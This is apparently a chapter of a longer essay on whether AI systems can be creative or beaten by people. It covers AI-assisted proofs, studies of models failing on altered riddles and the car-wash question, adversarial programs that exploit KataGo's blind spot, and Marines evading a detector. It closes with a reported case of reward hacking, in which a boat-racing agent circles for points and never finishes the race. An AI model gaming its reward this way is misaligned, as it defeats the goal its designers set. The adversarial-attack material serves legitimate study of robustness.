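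Two other mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems and kept drafts in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had used those drafts. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it became public, but at first it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that an internal OpenAI investigation later concluded that Buckmaster's Codex prompts could not have influenced the system. No outside body has settled the matter, so it is still uncertain how much of the solution the model found on its own.

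The proof comes with a Lean version, and Clay said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled". Clay's review will take much longer, because a solution must be in print for two years and win general acceptance. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a stronger result, a breakdown without any outside force. At the end of that month, nobody outside their team could fully check the claim, because they had not yet released some of the numerical data behind it.

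OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a similar history. In October 2026 the company announced a proof that the theory is mathematically sound, which is the first half of another Clay problem. A committee of five physicists confirmed on 10 November that the Lean version proves the right statement, although they do not claim to fully understand the written proof. The proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says he believes that ten researchers like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s. He doubts that the second half will be solved soon, because there is no comparable work for a model to build on. His forecast could serve as a test of whether models can solve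 such problems without an existing human research programme to complete.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest candidate for a discovery that needed a new idea is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 after working on it with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the number of primes below any given size stays as close as possible to the standard estimate.

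Alpöge built on a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov put an upper limit on the number of solutions an equation can have by constructing a polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution, as (x − 1)³ is zero three times at x = 1. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for ten of them, there can be at most ten solutions. Stepanov used calculus to count the repeats, but calculus doesn't work the same way on whole numbers.

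*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which a chain of transformations called theta lifts replaces calculus. Alpöge says he guided the work to the right situation by combining two ideas from a simpler problem. Claude then proposed a chain of √X transformations for a sum over the whole numbers up to X, so a sum up to a million would need 1,000 transformations. Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and supplied many other steps of this kind.

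The published proof is 17 million lines of Lean. On 21 November the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's library, and the organisation that develops Lean certified the statement and the proof as correct. Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that another team has since cut the proof to about 76,000 lines and also called it correct.

Tao had said in March 2026 that the problem would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The first would come close to transformational creativity, and the second would be combinational. The work Alpöge describes looks more like a new connection, since it uses tools from another part of number theory to carry Stepanov's argument over to whole numbers. But his summary is nearly the only evidence of who had which idea. He works for the company that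 makes Claude, and he admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. If his account is right, Claude supplied important ideas within an approach that a person had chosen.

Mathematicians also want more from a proof than certainty. James Maynard of the University of Oxford, who was 98 or 99% sure that the proof was right, said "we really wanted to know why it was true". Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) also quotes the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote "now the work on RH can begin". Someone will have to extract the ideas from the code before mathematicians can judge how new they are. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo has released a draft proof of more than 900 pages that he wrote without AI. It still has gaps, but if he can repair them, he will have shown that people could have solved the problem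 without a machine.

### The enzyme dispute

Scientific claims usually have to be checked by experiment, and even when a result is correct, it may be unclear where it came from. Reuters reported that on 23 September 2026 Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. Enzymes are proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions. But according to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

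Laboratory tests could confirm what the enzymes do, but not who first recognised the system. If the group's account is right, people chose the subject and may have given Claude the central idea, though Claude could still have noticed something they had missed. The best evidence would be a dated record of what the researchers knew, what they gave the model and what it added. Without such a record, the enzyme system is not a clear counterexample to the impossibility claim, because a counterexample needs an idea that did not come from the user.

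### Research ideas before and after the work

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University had 49 language-processing researchers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals for new studies on the same seven topics. Another program ranked the model's proposals and picked the best, though in one condition Si made the final choice himself. Experts who didn't know where the proposals came from gave the model's an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the people's. They were rating written proposals, however, and a new idea may look better on paper than it turns out to be. Of the 4,000 ideas the model produced on each topic, only about 200 were not duplicates.

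For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues had 43 researchers carry out proposals from the first study. Each researcher received a random proposal, spent more than 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Other experts then rated the papers without knowing whether each idea came from a person or the model. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the people's ideas, including on novelty, and the people's ideas scored higher on many measures. The model had looked more original in the first study partly because reviewers could not yet see which ideas would work. Both studies tested ideas from a model released in 2024, so they support the performance claim only for models of that time.

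Newer models had disappointing results at a later stage of research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering and wrote up their results, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both write-ups. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended in much the same way. These researchers knew the questions better than anyone, though they may have favoured their own approach. Two papers are too few to estimate how often such agents would fail, but they show that agents can complete the technical work and still not produce research that experts accept.

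The results in mathematics are very different. A model working on a conjecture has an exact target and can keep trying until Lean accepts a proof. There is no comparable check when an agent working on an open-ended question has to decide which experiments are worth running and whether the results mean anything.

### Who chose the problem?

The main cases differ in how much people contributed:

| Case | Who chose the problem | Who proposed the idea | Who or what selected the result | Boden's kind |
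|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture 74 | Erdős and colleagues posed it, Bloom picked it | GPT-6 Astra | Lean | Exploratory |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | OpenAI, from Clay's list | OpenAI's model, using a human approach | Lean, with Clay's review to come | Exploratory |
| Yang–Mills, first half | OpenAI, from Clay's list | OpenAI's model, extending Balaban's work | Lean and five physicists | Exploratory |
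| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge and Claude | Lean | Combinational |
| Enzyme system | The Copenhagen group, by its own account | Disputed | Anthropic, which announced it | Unclear |
| Research proposals, 2024 | Si and colleagues set the topics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A ranking program or Si, then expert reviewers | Mostly combinational |
| Two unpublished papers | Their authors | Claude Opus 4.8 agents chose how to answer | The authors, who rejected both results | Exploratory at most |

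People chose the problem or the topic every time, and that choice is a large part of research. Adamczewski and Bloom note that Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems, and that their test measures how well a model solves problems, not how well it finds them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma, a smaller result on the way to a theorem, is often much harder than proving it. A model that writes a long proof must find many such statements itself, so it does some problem-finding within its assigned task.

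Models also sometimes produce results that nobody asked for. In August 2026 Anthropic described a finding about the Riemann zeta function that Claude made during a failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The finding extended earlier mathematicians' ideas, and Claude suggested that a human number theorist check it. This is a small step towards a model choosing its own problem, although a person still chose the subject.

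None of these cases is yet a clear example of a machine changing the rules of a field. Astra also disproved a conjecture that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem, which changes what mathematicians believe but not how they work. The Riemann proof could become such an example if number theorists reorganise their subject around its methods, but they have had it only since November.

Mathematicians' standard for accepting a proof does seem to be changing. For centuries, they accepted a proof after experts had read it and agreed it was sound. Now some accept proofs that no person has read in full. AI systems prompted this change by producing proofs too long to read. But people developed Lean, the software used to check proofs, and people are deciding whether passing its check is enough.

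## Can an illogical or trick question defeat a language model?

In "I, Mudd", a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*, Captain Kirk defeats an android called Norman with a paradox. Kirk tells Norman that everything Harry Mudd says is a lie, and Mudd then says that he is lying. Norman can't work out whether to believe him and shuts down. Other stories use the same device, which fits the common belief that a machine can only follow logic and that a person can beat it by being illogical.

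### What a contradiction does in logic

The scene has some basis in logic. In classical logic, anyone who accepts a contradiction can derive every other sentence from it. Suppose someone accepts both that a door is locked and that it is not locked:

1. The door is locked.
2. So the door is locked or the moon is made of cheese, because an "or" statement is true if either part is true.
3. The door is not locked.
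4. So the moon is made of cheese.

Logicians call this explosion. A reasoner that accepted one contradiction and everything that follows from it would accept every statement and its denial, so its conclusions would be useless.

"This sentence is false" seems to supply a contradiction. If it is true, then it is false, as it says. If it is false, then what it says is correct, so it is true. Philosophers disagree about which assumption to give up, and some prefer logics in which a contradiction doesn't imply every statement.

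Even a simple program would not break down as Norman does. A program that repeatedly replaces x with NOT x produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on until someone stops it. Engineers connect an odd number of NOT gates in a ring to get this alternation, which makes a useful timing signal. A contradiction would do more harm to a program that derives conclusions from a list of axioms, if a user could add both a sentence and its denial to the list.

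A language model treats the user's sentence as text to continue, not as an axiom. It calculates probabilities for the next token with the same arithmetic it would use on a recipe. Its training text contains many discussions of this paradox, so it is likely to explain why the sentence causes trouble. The model may contradict itself, but no rule makes it derive every other statement from the contradiction. If it started repeating itself endlessly, a limit on the length of its answer would stop it.

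A paradox can defeat a rule that someone has to follow to the letter. In *Don Quixote*, a law lets travellers cross a bridge if they truthfully say where they are going and sends them to the gallows if they lie. One man swears he is going to die on those gallows. Hanging him would make his oath true, and letting him pass would make it false, so the judges can't obey the law. Sancho Panza, who is governor at the time, can make an exception, and he tells them to let the man go.

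### An irrelevant sentence about cats

The questions that do cause errors in language models are usually much more ordinary. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added short, irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems. One of them, "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives", more than doubled the chance that a model would get the problem wrong.

The researchers found such sentences by testing them on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, and then used them on DeepSeek R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Overall, wrong answers became more than four times as likely, an increase of over 300%. Most answers can still be right after such an increase. For example, a model that normally got 2 problems in 100 wrong would now get about 8 wrong. Safety News' *Outfox AI with a cat* reports increases of up to 700% for some models, and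 says the sentences often made answers much longer even when they were correct.

A newer experiment gives some reason to think that ordinary irrelevant remarks now do little harm. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added an irrelevant clause, such as one about the colour of a couch's cover, to questions about everyday choices. Across ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, this changed the rate of correct choices by at most about two percentage points. But Rajeev and colleagues had picked their sentences because they caused errors, and had used them on mathematics problems, so the newer result doesn't show that current models would resist those sentences.

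Unusual wording has also weakened the safeguards that developers build into models.

### Familiar riddles with a different answer

In a well-known riddle, something lives if you feed it and dies if you give it water. The answer is fire. In an altered version, the thing thrives on water, so the answer is a plant or some other living thing. Anyone who still answers "fire" has recognised the riddle without noticing the change.

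For *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each so that the plain answer became correct. They gave both versions to nine models, ten times each, and to 100 adults, who each answered six questions.

| Who answered | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
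| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

About 91% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick where there was none. To test whether memorization was responsible, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

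One would expect this of a program that learned by predicting text. The altered riddle shares nearly all its words with a riddle that appeared many times in the training text with the answer "fire", so the single word "thrive" has to outweigh all the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score shows that it can. That model remembered as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still answered most of the altered ones correctly.

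Earlier studies found the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) took problems in which more workers make more of a product and rewrote them as similar-looking problems about people walking together, where the size of the group doesn't affect the distance. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 33.3%. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues wrote 149 variations on 25 classic puzzles. OpenAI's o3, which reasons in writing before it answers, solved 59.7% of them, while GPT-4o, which doesn't, solved 29.5%. Some of the variations are odd puzzles themselves. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without wetting its fur, and in a multiple-choice version, the model has to choose whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald.

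These studies used different puzzles, so their scores don't form a trend. Fascendini and colleagues' riddles provide better evidence because both older and newer models were tested on them. The weakness shrank in Google's models but not in OpenAI's. On the altered versions, scores rose from 47.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 86.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but went from 46.1% with GPT-4.1 to 43.3% with GPT-5.4. The researchers ran all nine models without extended reasoning, and the models might have done better with it.

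### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a question about a car wash spread across social media. The user wants to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. He should drive, because the car has to be there. All four chatbots in the original post told him to walk.

Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service, put the question to 53 of them. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 answered correctly on a single try, but only five, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, did so ten times out of ten. GPT-5 was right seven times, and 33 models were never right. Perplexity's Sonar got the answer right once for a bad reason, arguing that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than a short drive.

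A different prompt can help a lot. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered correctly in none of 20 trials when given only the question, but in 85% of trials when told to write out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering. With the same instructions, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026). But when those instructions were part of a longer prompt, like those that companies write for their products, it was right in 0% or 30% of trials, depending on the prompt.

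### How distance competes with the need for the car

Li and colleagues investigated how the distance leads models to the wrong answer. They took seven models whose probabilities they could read directly and calculated a score:

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score means that the model prefers walking. The researchers changed the distance to the car wash in steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. If the models had understood that the car must come too, their preference for driving to the car wash would not have depended on the distance. Instead, the car-wash scores fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee-shop scores, only from a lower starting point:

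s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee shop) + δ

Here δ is the effect of mentioning the car wash, a roughly constant negative number. Suppose a model gives walking to a nearby coffee shop a score of 8 and δ is −5. Its score for walking to the car wash is then 3, so it recommends walking. At a greater distance, the coffee-shop score might be 4 and the car-wash score −1, so the model recommends driving. The six models that failed switched to driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

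The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving at every distance, but its scores still followed the same curve. Its preference for walking was weak, with a score of only 0.9 for a coffee shop 10 metres away. Adding its δ of −2.5 gives −1.6, which makes "drive" about five times as likely as "walk". It answered the original question correctly because its general preference for walking was weaker than the other models'.

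A right answer to the car-wash question is therefore weak evidence that a model has noticed the hidden requirement. Li and colleagues dealt with this by writing 100 pairs of questions. In each pair, a small change removes the requirement and reverses the right answer. For example, changing a couch to a lamp means that someone can carry the object home. A model that has noticed the requirement should change its answer, while one that always picks the more cautious option will not. The researchers ran the test on models as they stood in July 2026. The table gives the results for five of the ten models, and for the people who checked the questions:

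| Who answered | Chose the cautious option when it was needed | Chose it when it was not needed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| People | 96% | 10% |

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro did as well as people at telling the two versions apart. The human figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers kept only questions on which at least four of the five people agreed. Most of the models now rarely miss hidden requirements, but they sometimes assume one where none exists. They still often miss the requirement in questions like the original. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model chose to drive only 46% of the time.

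Telling a model to be more careful does not reliably help. Li and colleagues tried three kinds of instruction on four models, including one to list the conditions that the goal requires. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved a model's ability to tell the versions apart, and that improvement was small. Listing the conditions mostly made GPT-5.4 choose the cautious option more often when it wasn't needed.

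### Tasks that nobody could carry out

Models do worse when a question describes an impossible task and gives numbers to calculate with. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 such questions. The tasks include lighting a lighter 50 metres underwater, filling up a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and carrying water in a slotted spoon. A model passed only if it pointed out the problem and did not then give a plan or a result.

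Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 54.8%, and GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%. Their previous versions, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored 44.5% and 41.2%. Eight of the 12 models scored below 30%. Models did worse the more irrelevant numbers a question contained. These percentages don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept questions that a strong model had already got wrong.

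The scoring also groups two different kinds of failure together. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, passed 27.1% of the questions, missed the problem completely in 28.6%, and recognised the problem but carried out the task anyway in another 44.0%. For example, a model can know that a lighter won't work underwater and still calculate how much fuel it will use there. When Wu and colleagues asked models about cases of this kind again without the original task, the models could often state the fact they had failed to act on.

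### How close models are to people on SimpleBench

SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* gives a human score, which many trick-question tests lack. The test has more than 200 multiple-choice questions covering objects in space and time, social situations, and misleading wording. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview (2024) scored 41.7%, and SimpleBench later listed Gemini 3 Pro (2025) at 76.4%. Claude Fable (2026) scored 81.9%.

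The gap has shrunk from 42 points to less than two, or about four questions out of 200. Nine people are too few to show that a gap this small is real. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the human average would be about 3.3 points, which is larger than the gap. The models also had a slight advantage. According to Epoch AI, the standard prompt describes the model as an expert at reasoning that always picks the most realistic answer, which helps on a test with many unrealistic answers.

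### People also repeat a practised solution

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people measured out water with three jars. In one problem the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task was to get 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems with the same solution, people got jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and had to measure 20. The practised method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but 23 − 3 is quicker. Most of the people who had practised used the long method, while people who hadn't usually found the short one. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, the long method fails because it gives 42, and many of the practised people didn't find 28 − 3.

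The models' mistakes on altered riddles look similar, but in the riddle experiment the models had far more practice than the people. Fascendini and colleagues dropped the 8 trials out of 600 in which a participant already knew the riddle. The remaining people therefore had almost no stock answers to repeat, while some models could recite many of the riddles. A fairer comparison would teach people the original riddles before giving them the altered ones. People would probably still do better than Claude Opus 4.6, but the gap might be smaller.

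People also make mistakes on the car-wash question. Rapidata, a company that collects human answers online, gave 10,000 people the same choice that Opper had given the models, and 71.5% correctly chose to drive. Some of the rest may have clicked without reading carefully. The trained raters in Li and colleagues' study had fewer reasons to rush, and they chose correctly about 96% of the time when a hidden requirement applied, though on different questions. People's scores on an easy question can depend more on how carefully they read it than on their ability to work out the answer.

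*A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) makes a related criticism of an earlier study in which models did worse than people at understanding simple statements. It argues that the study overestimated the people and underestimated the models, and that people and weaker models had trouble with the same questions.

### Do these failures show that illogic beats machines?

None of the questions that models got wrong was illogical. Logically, the owner in the car-wash question should drive, because a car wash can clean only a car that is there, and walking leaves the car at home. A simple program that knew those two facts and applied strict logic would get the answer right at any distance, including the 50 metres in the question, but it would be useless on questions its programmer hadn't foreseen. A language model gets it wrong because the advice for short distances is usually to walk,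 and it gives too little weight to the fact that the car has to be at the car wash.

The results on the altered riddles fit even less well with the common belief that machines are weak because they can only follow logic. Models failed on these riddles by being too inventive, while people did well by taking the words literally. If the belief were right, the original riddles should have been harder for models, but models did much better than people on those, though partly from memory.

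These tests support the performance claim for many models released up to mid-2026, on questions that look familiar but have an unfamiliar answer. Anyone exploiting this would need to know the particular model's weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly every time in Opper's test but got about two thirds of the altered riddles wrong, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got most of those riddles right. Finding questions that fool a model can also take a lot of work. Wu and colleagues had experts write the first examples, used three checking programs to confirm that each trap was sound, and rewrote questions that a strong model had solved. Each question needed a clear right answer, so the question writers had to reason carefully.

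## Can an unforeseen move beat a machine in a contest?

Someone writing a trick question can reword it until a model fails, but a player in a contest faces an opponent that responds to every move. People have still won some contests by doing something the machine was not prepared for. How much those wins show depends on who found the winning idea, why it worked and how long it kept working.

### Two surprises in Seoul

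In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. They try to surround territory and capture stones by filling every empty point next to them. In March 2016 Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, played five games against DeepMind's AlphaGo. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, losing only the fourth game.

AlphaGo made the most famous surprise move of the match, a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge at move 37 of the second game. Go players learn early to play a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, quotes David Silver, one of AlphaGo's creators, as saying that some people thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. AlphaGo had started by learning to imitate human games, and it estimated the chance of a person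 choosing this move at about one in 10,000. It chose the move anyway because it had also learned, from millions of games against itself, to judge moves by how often they led to wins. Silver says the move ended up winning the game, but that may be too strong, because the professional player An Younggil thought the lead changed hands several times afterwards.

Lee played a surprising move of his own two games later. He had put his earlier defeats down partly to pressure and missed opportunities, according to Tracy in *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google’s AlphaGo at Go*. At move 78, he wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the middle of the board, and AlphaGo replied badly. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said the mistake came at move 79, when the program still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. That estimate did not drop sharply until about move 87. Lee won, and Fortune's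 *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016) reported the win the same day.

Lee found move 78 by himself during the game, but later analysis suggested that it would have failed against the best reply. The move won him that game because of a flaw in one version of AlphaGo, and DeepMind went on to build better versions. One of them beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017. When Lee retired in 2019, he called AI "an entity that cannot be defeated".

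### Closed positions in chess

Chess players had a method that worked for longer. The chess programs of the 1980s and 1990s examined sequences of moves and replies to a certain depth, then scored the resulting positions with a formula. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking four turns ahead gives 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, sequences, and looking eight ahead gives more than two trillion. Programs could skip many of these, but they still had to stop somewhere, and they could not account for anything that happened later.

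Players took advantage of programs' limited search depth by keeping the position closed. When the pawns block one another, there are few captures to calculate, and a player can take 15 moves to prepare an attack. A program that didn't search that far ahead might move its pieces back and forth until it was too late to defend. Garry Kasparov won a game like this against the program X3D Fritz in 2003, although their match ended in a 2–2 draw. In 2008 Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, one of the strongest programs of the time, in a very fast game that lasted 271 moves. He blocked the position and waited. A game is a draw if both players make 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and Rybka, whose formula showed it ahead, kept giving up material to avoid the draw until it was losing.

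Another tactic was to play a strange opening move that was missing from the program's stored list of openings. Most strange opening moves are weaker, though, and as programs improved, players lost more from the weaker position than they gained from the surprise.

In serious games, these methods stopped working in the mid-2000s. Ruslan Ponomariov's win over Fritz in November 2005 is usually cited as the last by a human against a leading program under normal tournament conditions. A year later the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost a match to Deep Fritz 4–2. People had found the programs' weakness themselves and used it for about two decades, but it came mainly from a limit on how far ahead they could search. Faster computers and better formulas reduced it and made programs stronger overall.

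### A ring of stones

The strongest case of people beating a superhuman program comes from Go, where greater overall strength did not remove the weakness they exploited. KataGo, a program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is far stronger than any person. Its strength depends on its number of "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits.

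Researchers trained a second program, called an adversary, to beat the Go program KataGo. In ordinary self-play, a program's opponent improves along with it, but the adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo, so any weakness remained for it to find. The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass when it should have played on, which ended the game with KataGo behind. This worked 99.9% of the time, but only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and started again.

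The next adversary found a deeper flaw. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo badly misjudged how much danger such a ring was in. It usually put its own chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often the estimate fell only one move before the capture. More searching helped, but not enough:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games the adversary won |
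|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. KataGo takes more than an hour per move at 10 million visits, even on an expensive home computer, so a user could not fix the problem just by letting it search longer.

The adversary beats KataGo, but it is a poor Go player that loses even to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Its wins therefore show that KataGo has a specific blind spot, but they are very weak evidence of who is better at Go.

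Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. He was one level below the top amateur ranking, according to the American Go Association. He then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on a Go server. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he had no computer help during play, unlike the human–computer teams that have competed in chess. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone.

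A search program found the weakness behind Pelrine's wins, though they are often described as a victory of human ingenuity. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had studied with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this flaw. Finding it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. People were the first to suspect a weakness, since one of the researchers had already built a board position that confused KataGo, and this inspired the project.

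People were also better at applying the idea to other programs. The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, because it chose its moves by predicting how KataGo would reply. Pelrine understood the general plan well enough to adapt it and beat Leela Zero, and other people have used it against several more programs.

### Why the flaw was hard to repair

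KataGo's developers responded quickly, and from December 2022 they started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring was forming. By May 2023, a new version using only 32 visits beat the original adversary in all 50 games. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different form of the same trick to win 47% of its games against that version when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

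Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this approach and two others. In one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program with a different type of network. They then trained new adversaries against each:

| Defence | Program's visits per move | Games a new adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on rings, version of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
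| Extra training on rings, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The adversary in the third row won 81% of its games, but only 4% when the program had 4,096 visits. Training on a known attack also protected well against that exact attack. But each time, the researchers could train an adversary that found another way to win, and most of the reliable ways involved a ring. The 91% adversary instead got KataGo to give away stones for no good reason.

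The new type of network tested a possible explanation for the weakness. KataGo used a convolutional network, the type that Kamb and Ganguli studied in image generators. KataGo's developer had suggested that the network's small windows led it to evaluate groups of stones by a local method that failed on large rings. The replacement, a transformer, uses attention to connect distant parts of the board. It had the same weakness, so small windows can't be the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn how to handle a ring.

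People learn to defend against the ring much faster than KataGo does. Tseng and colleagues write that it is easy to tell a beginner how, whereas KataGo trained on many examples and still lost to variations. This human strength let people keep using the trick, in some form, for at least a year and a half after its publication. However, the results only cover versions of KataGo up to May 2024, and later ones may resist better.

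### Somersaulting past a detector

Some US Marines fooled a machine without help from a search program. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA, the US military's research agency, was developing a robotic system to detect people approaching a squad. For six days, Marines walked around in front of it to supply training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach and touch the robot undetected.

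The system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, and Phil Root of DARPA told Scharre that "you could hear them giggling the whole time". Another held a stripped fir tree in front of him as he walked.

This is a simple case of the distribution shift that Landgrebe and Smith write about, because the people the system met on the seventh day did not move or look like the people in its training data. Suppose that it missed 1% of walkers and some unknown share, e, of somersaulters. Its average error on the training data was then:

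(1 × 0.01) + (0 × e) = 0.01

Nobody somersaulted during those six days, so e was multiplied by zero, and training did nothing to reduce it. Its value could have been anything up to 100% without changing the result. If everyone somersaults on the day of the test, the error is e.

To win a contest, an idea only has to be new to the opponent. The Marines' ideas were not new. The soldiers in *Macbeth* also advance on a castle behind branches, and children hide in boxes as a game. A human guard would probably have noticed a walking fir tree, because people know a great deal about trees from experience outside guard work.

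The story comes from one informal test, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that it did not show what AI could do even in 2023. DARPA could have filmed somersaults and boxes the next day and trained the system on them. Scharre argues more broadly that training data will always leave out other cases, and that people in a conflict will look for them. The experience with KataGo supports his first point, although a program did most of the searching in that case.

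### Machines also surprise people

In 2017 a program called Libratus surprised four professional poker players with its bets and beat them at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em. People usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, but Libratus sometimes bet thousands of dollars to win $100 or $200. Dharna and colleagues quote Noam Brown, one of its creators, as saying that good players had ignored such bets because they associated them with bad play. The professionals received a record of all the program's hands at the end of each day and still lost. Many top players now make these bets.

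Meta's program Diplodocus (2022) did something similar in a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players can't talk to each other. Each player commands a European power before the First World War, and experienced players try hard to defend their home territory. In one game Diplodocus, playing England, abandoned its whole homeland, recaptured it later and finished in a very strong position. Markus Zijlstra, an expert who worked with Meta's team, copied its habit of pushing into areas that are easy to defend, which helped him match its results for much of one tournament. He suspected that copying its riskiest opening would improve his average score too, but he wouldn't do it because he hated the idea of throwing away a good game.

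Programs have also met a stated goal in ways their designers never intended. Dharna and colleagues collected these examples, among others:

- Researchers trained a program on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. It never finished the race. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared, and it scored 20% more on average than human players, despite repeatedly catching fire.
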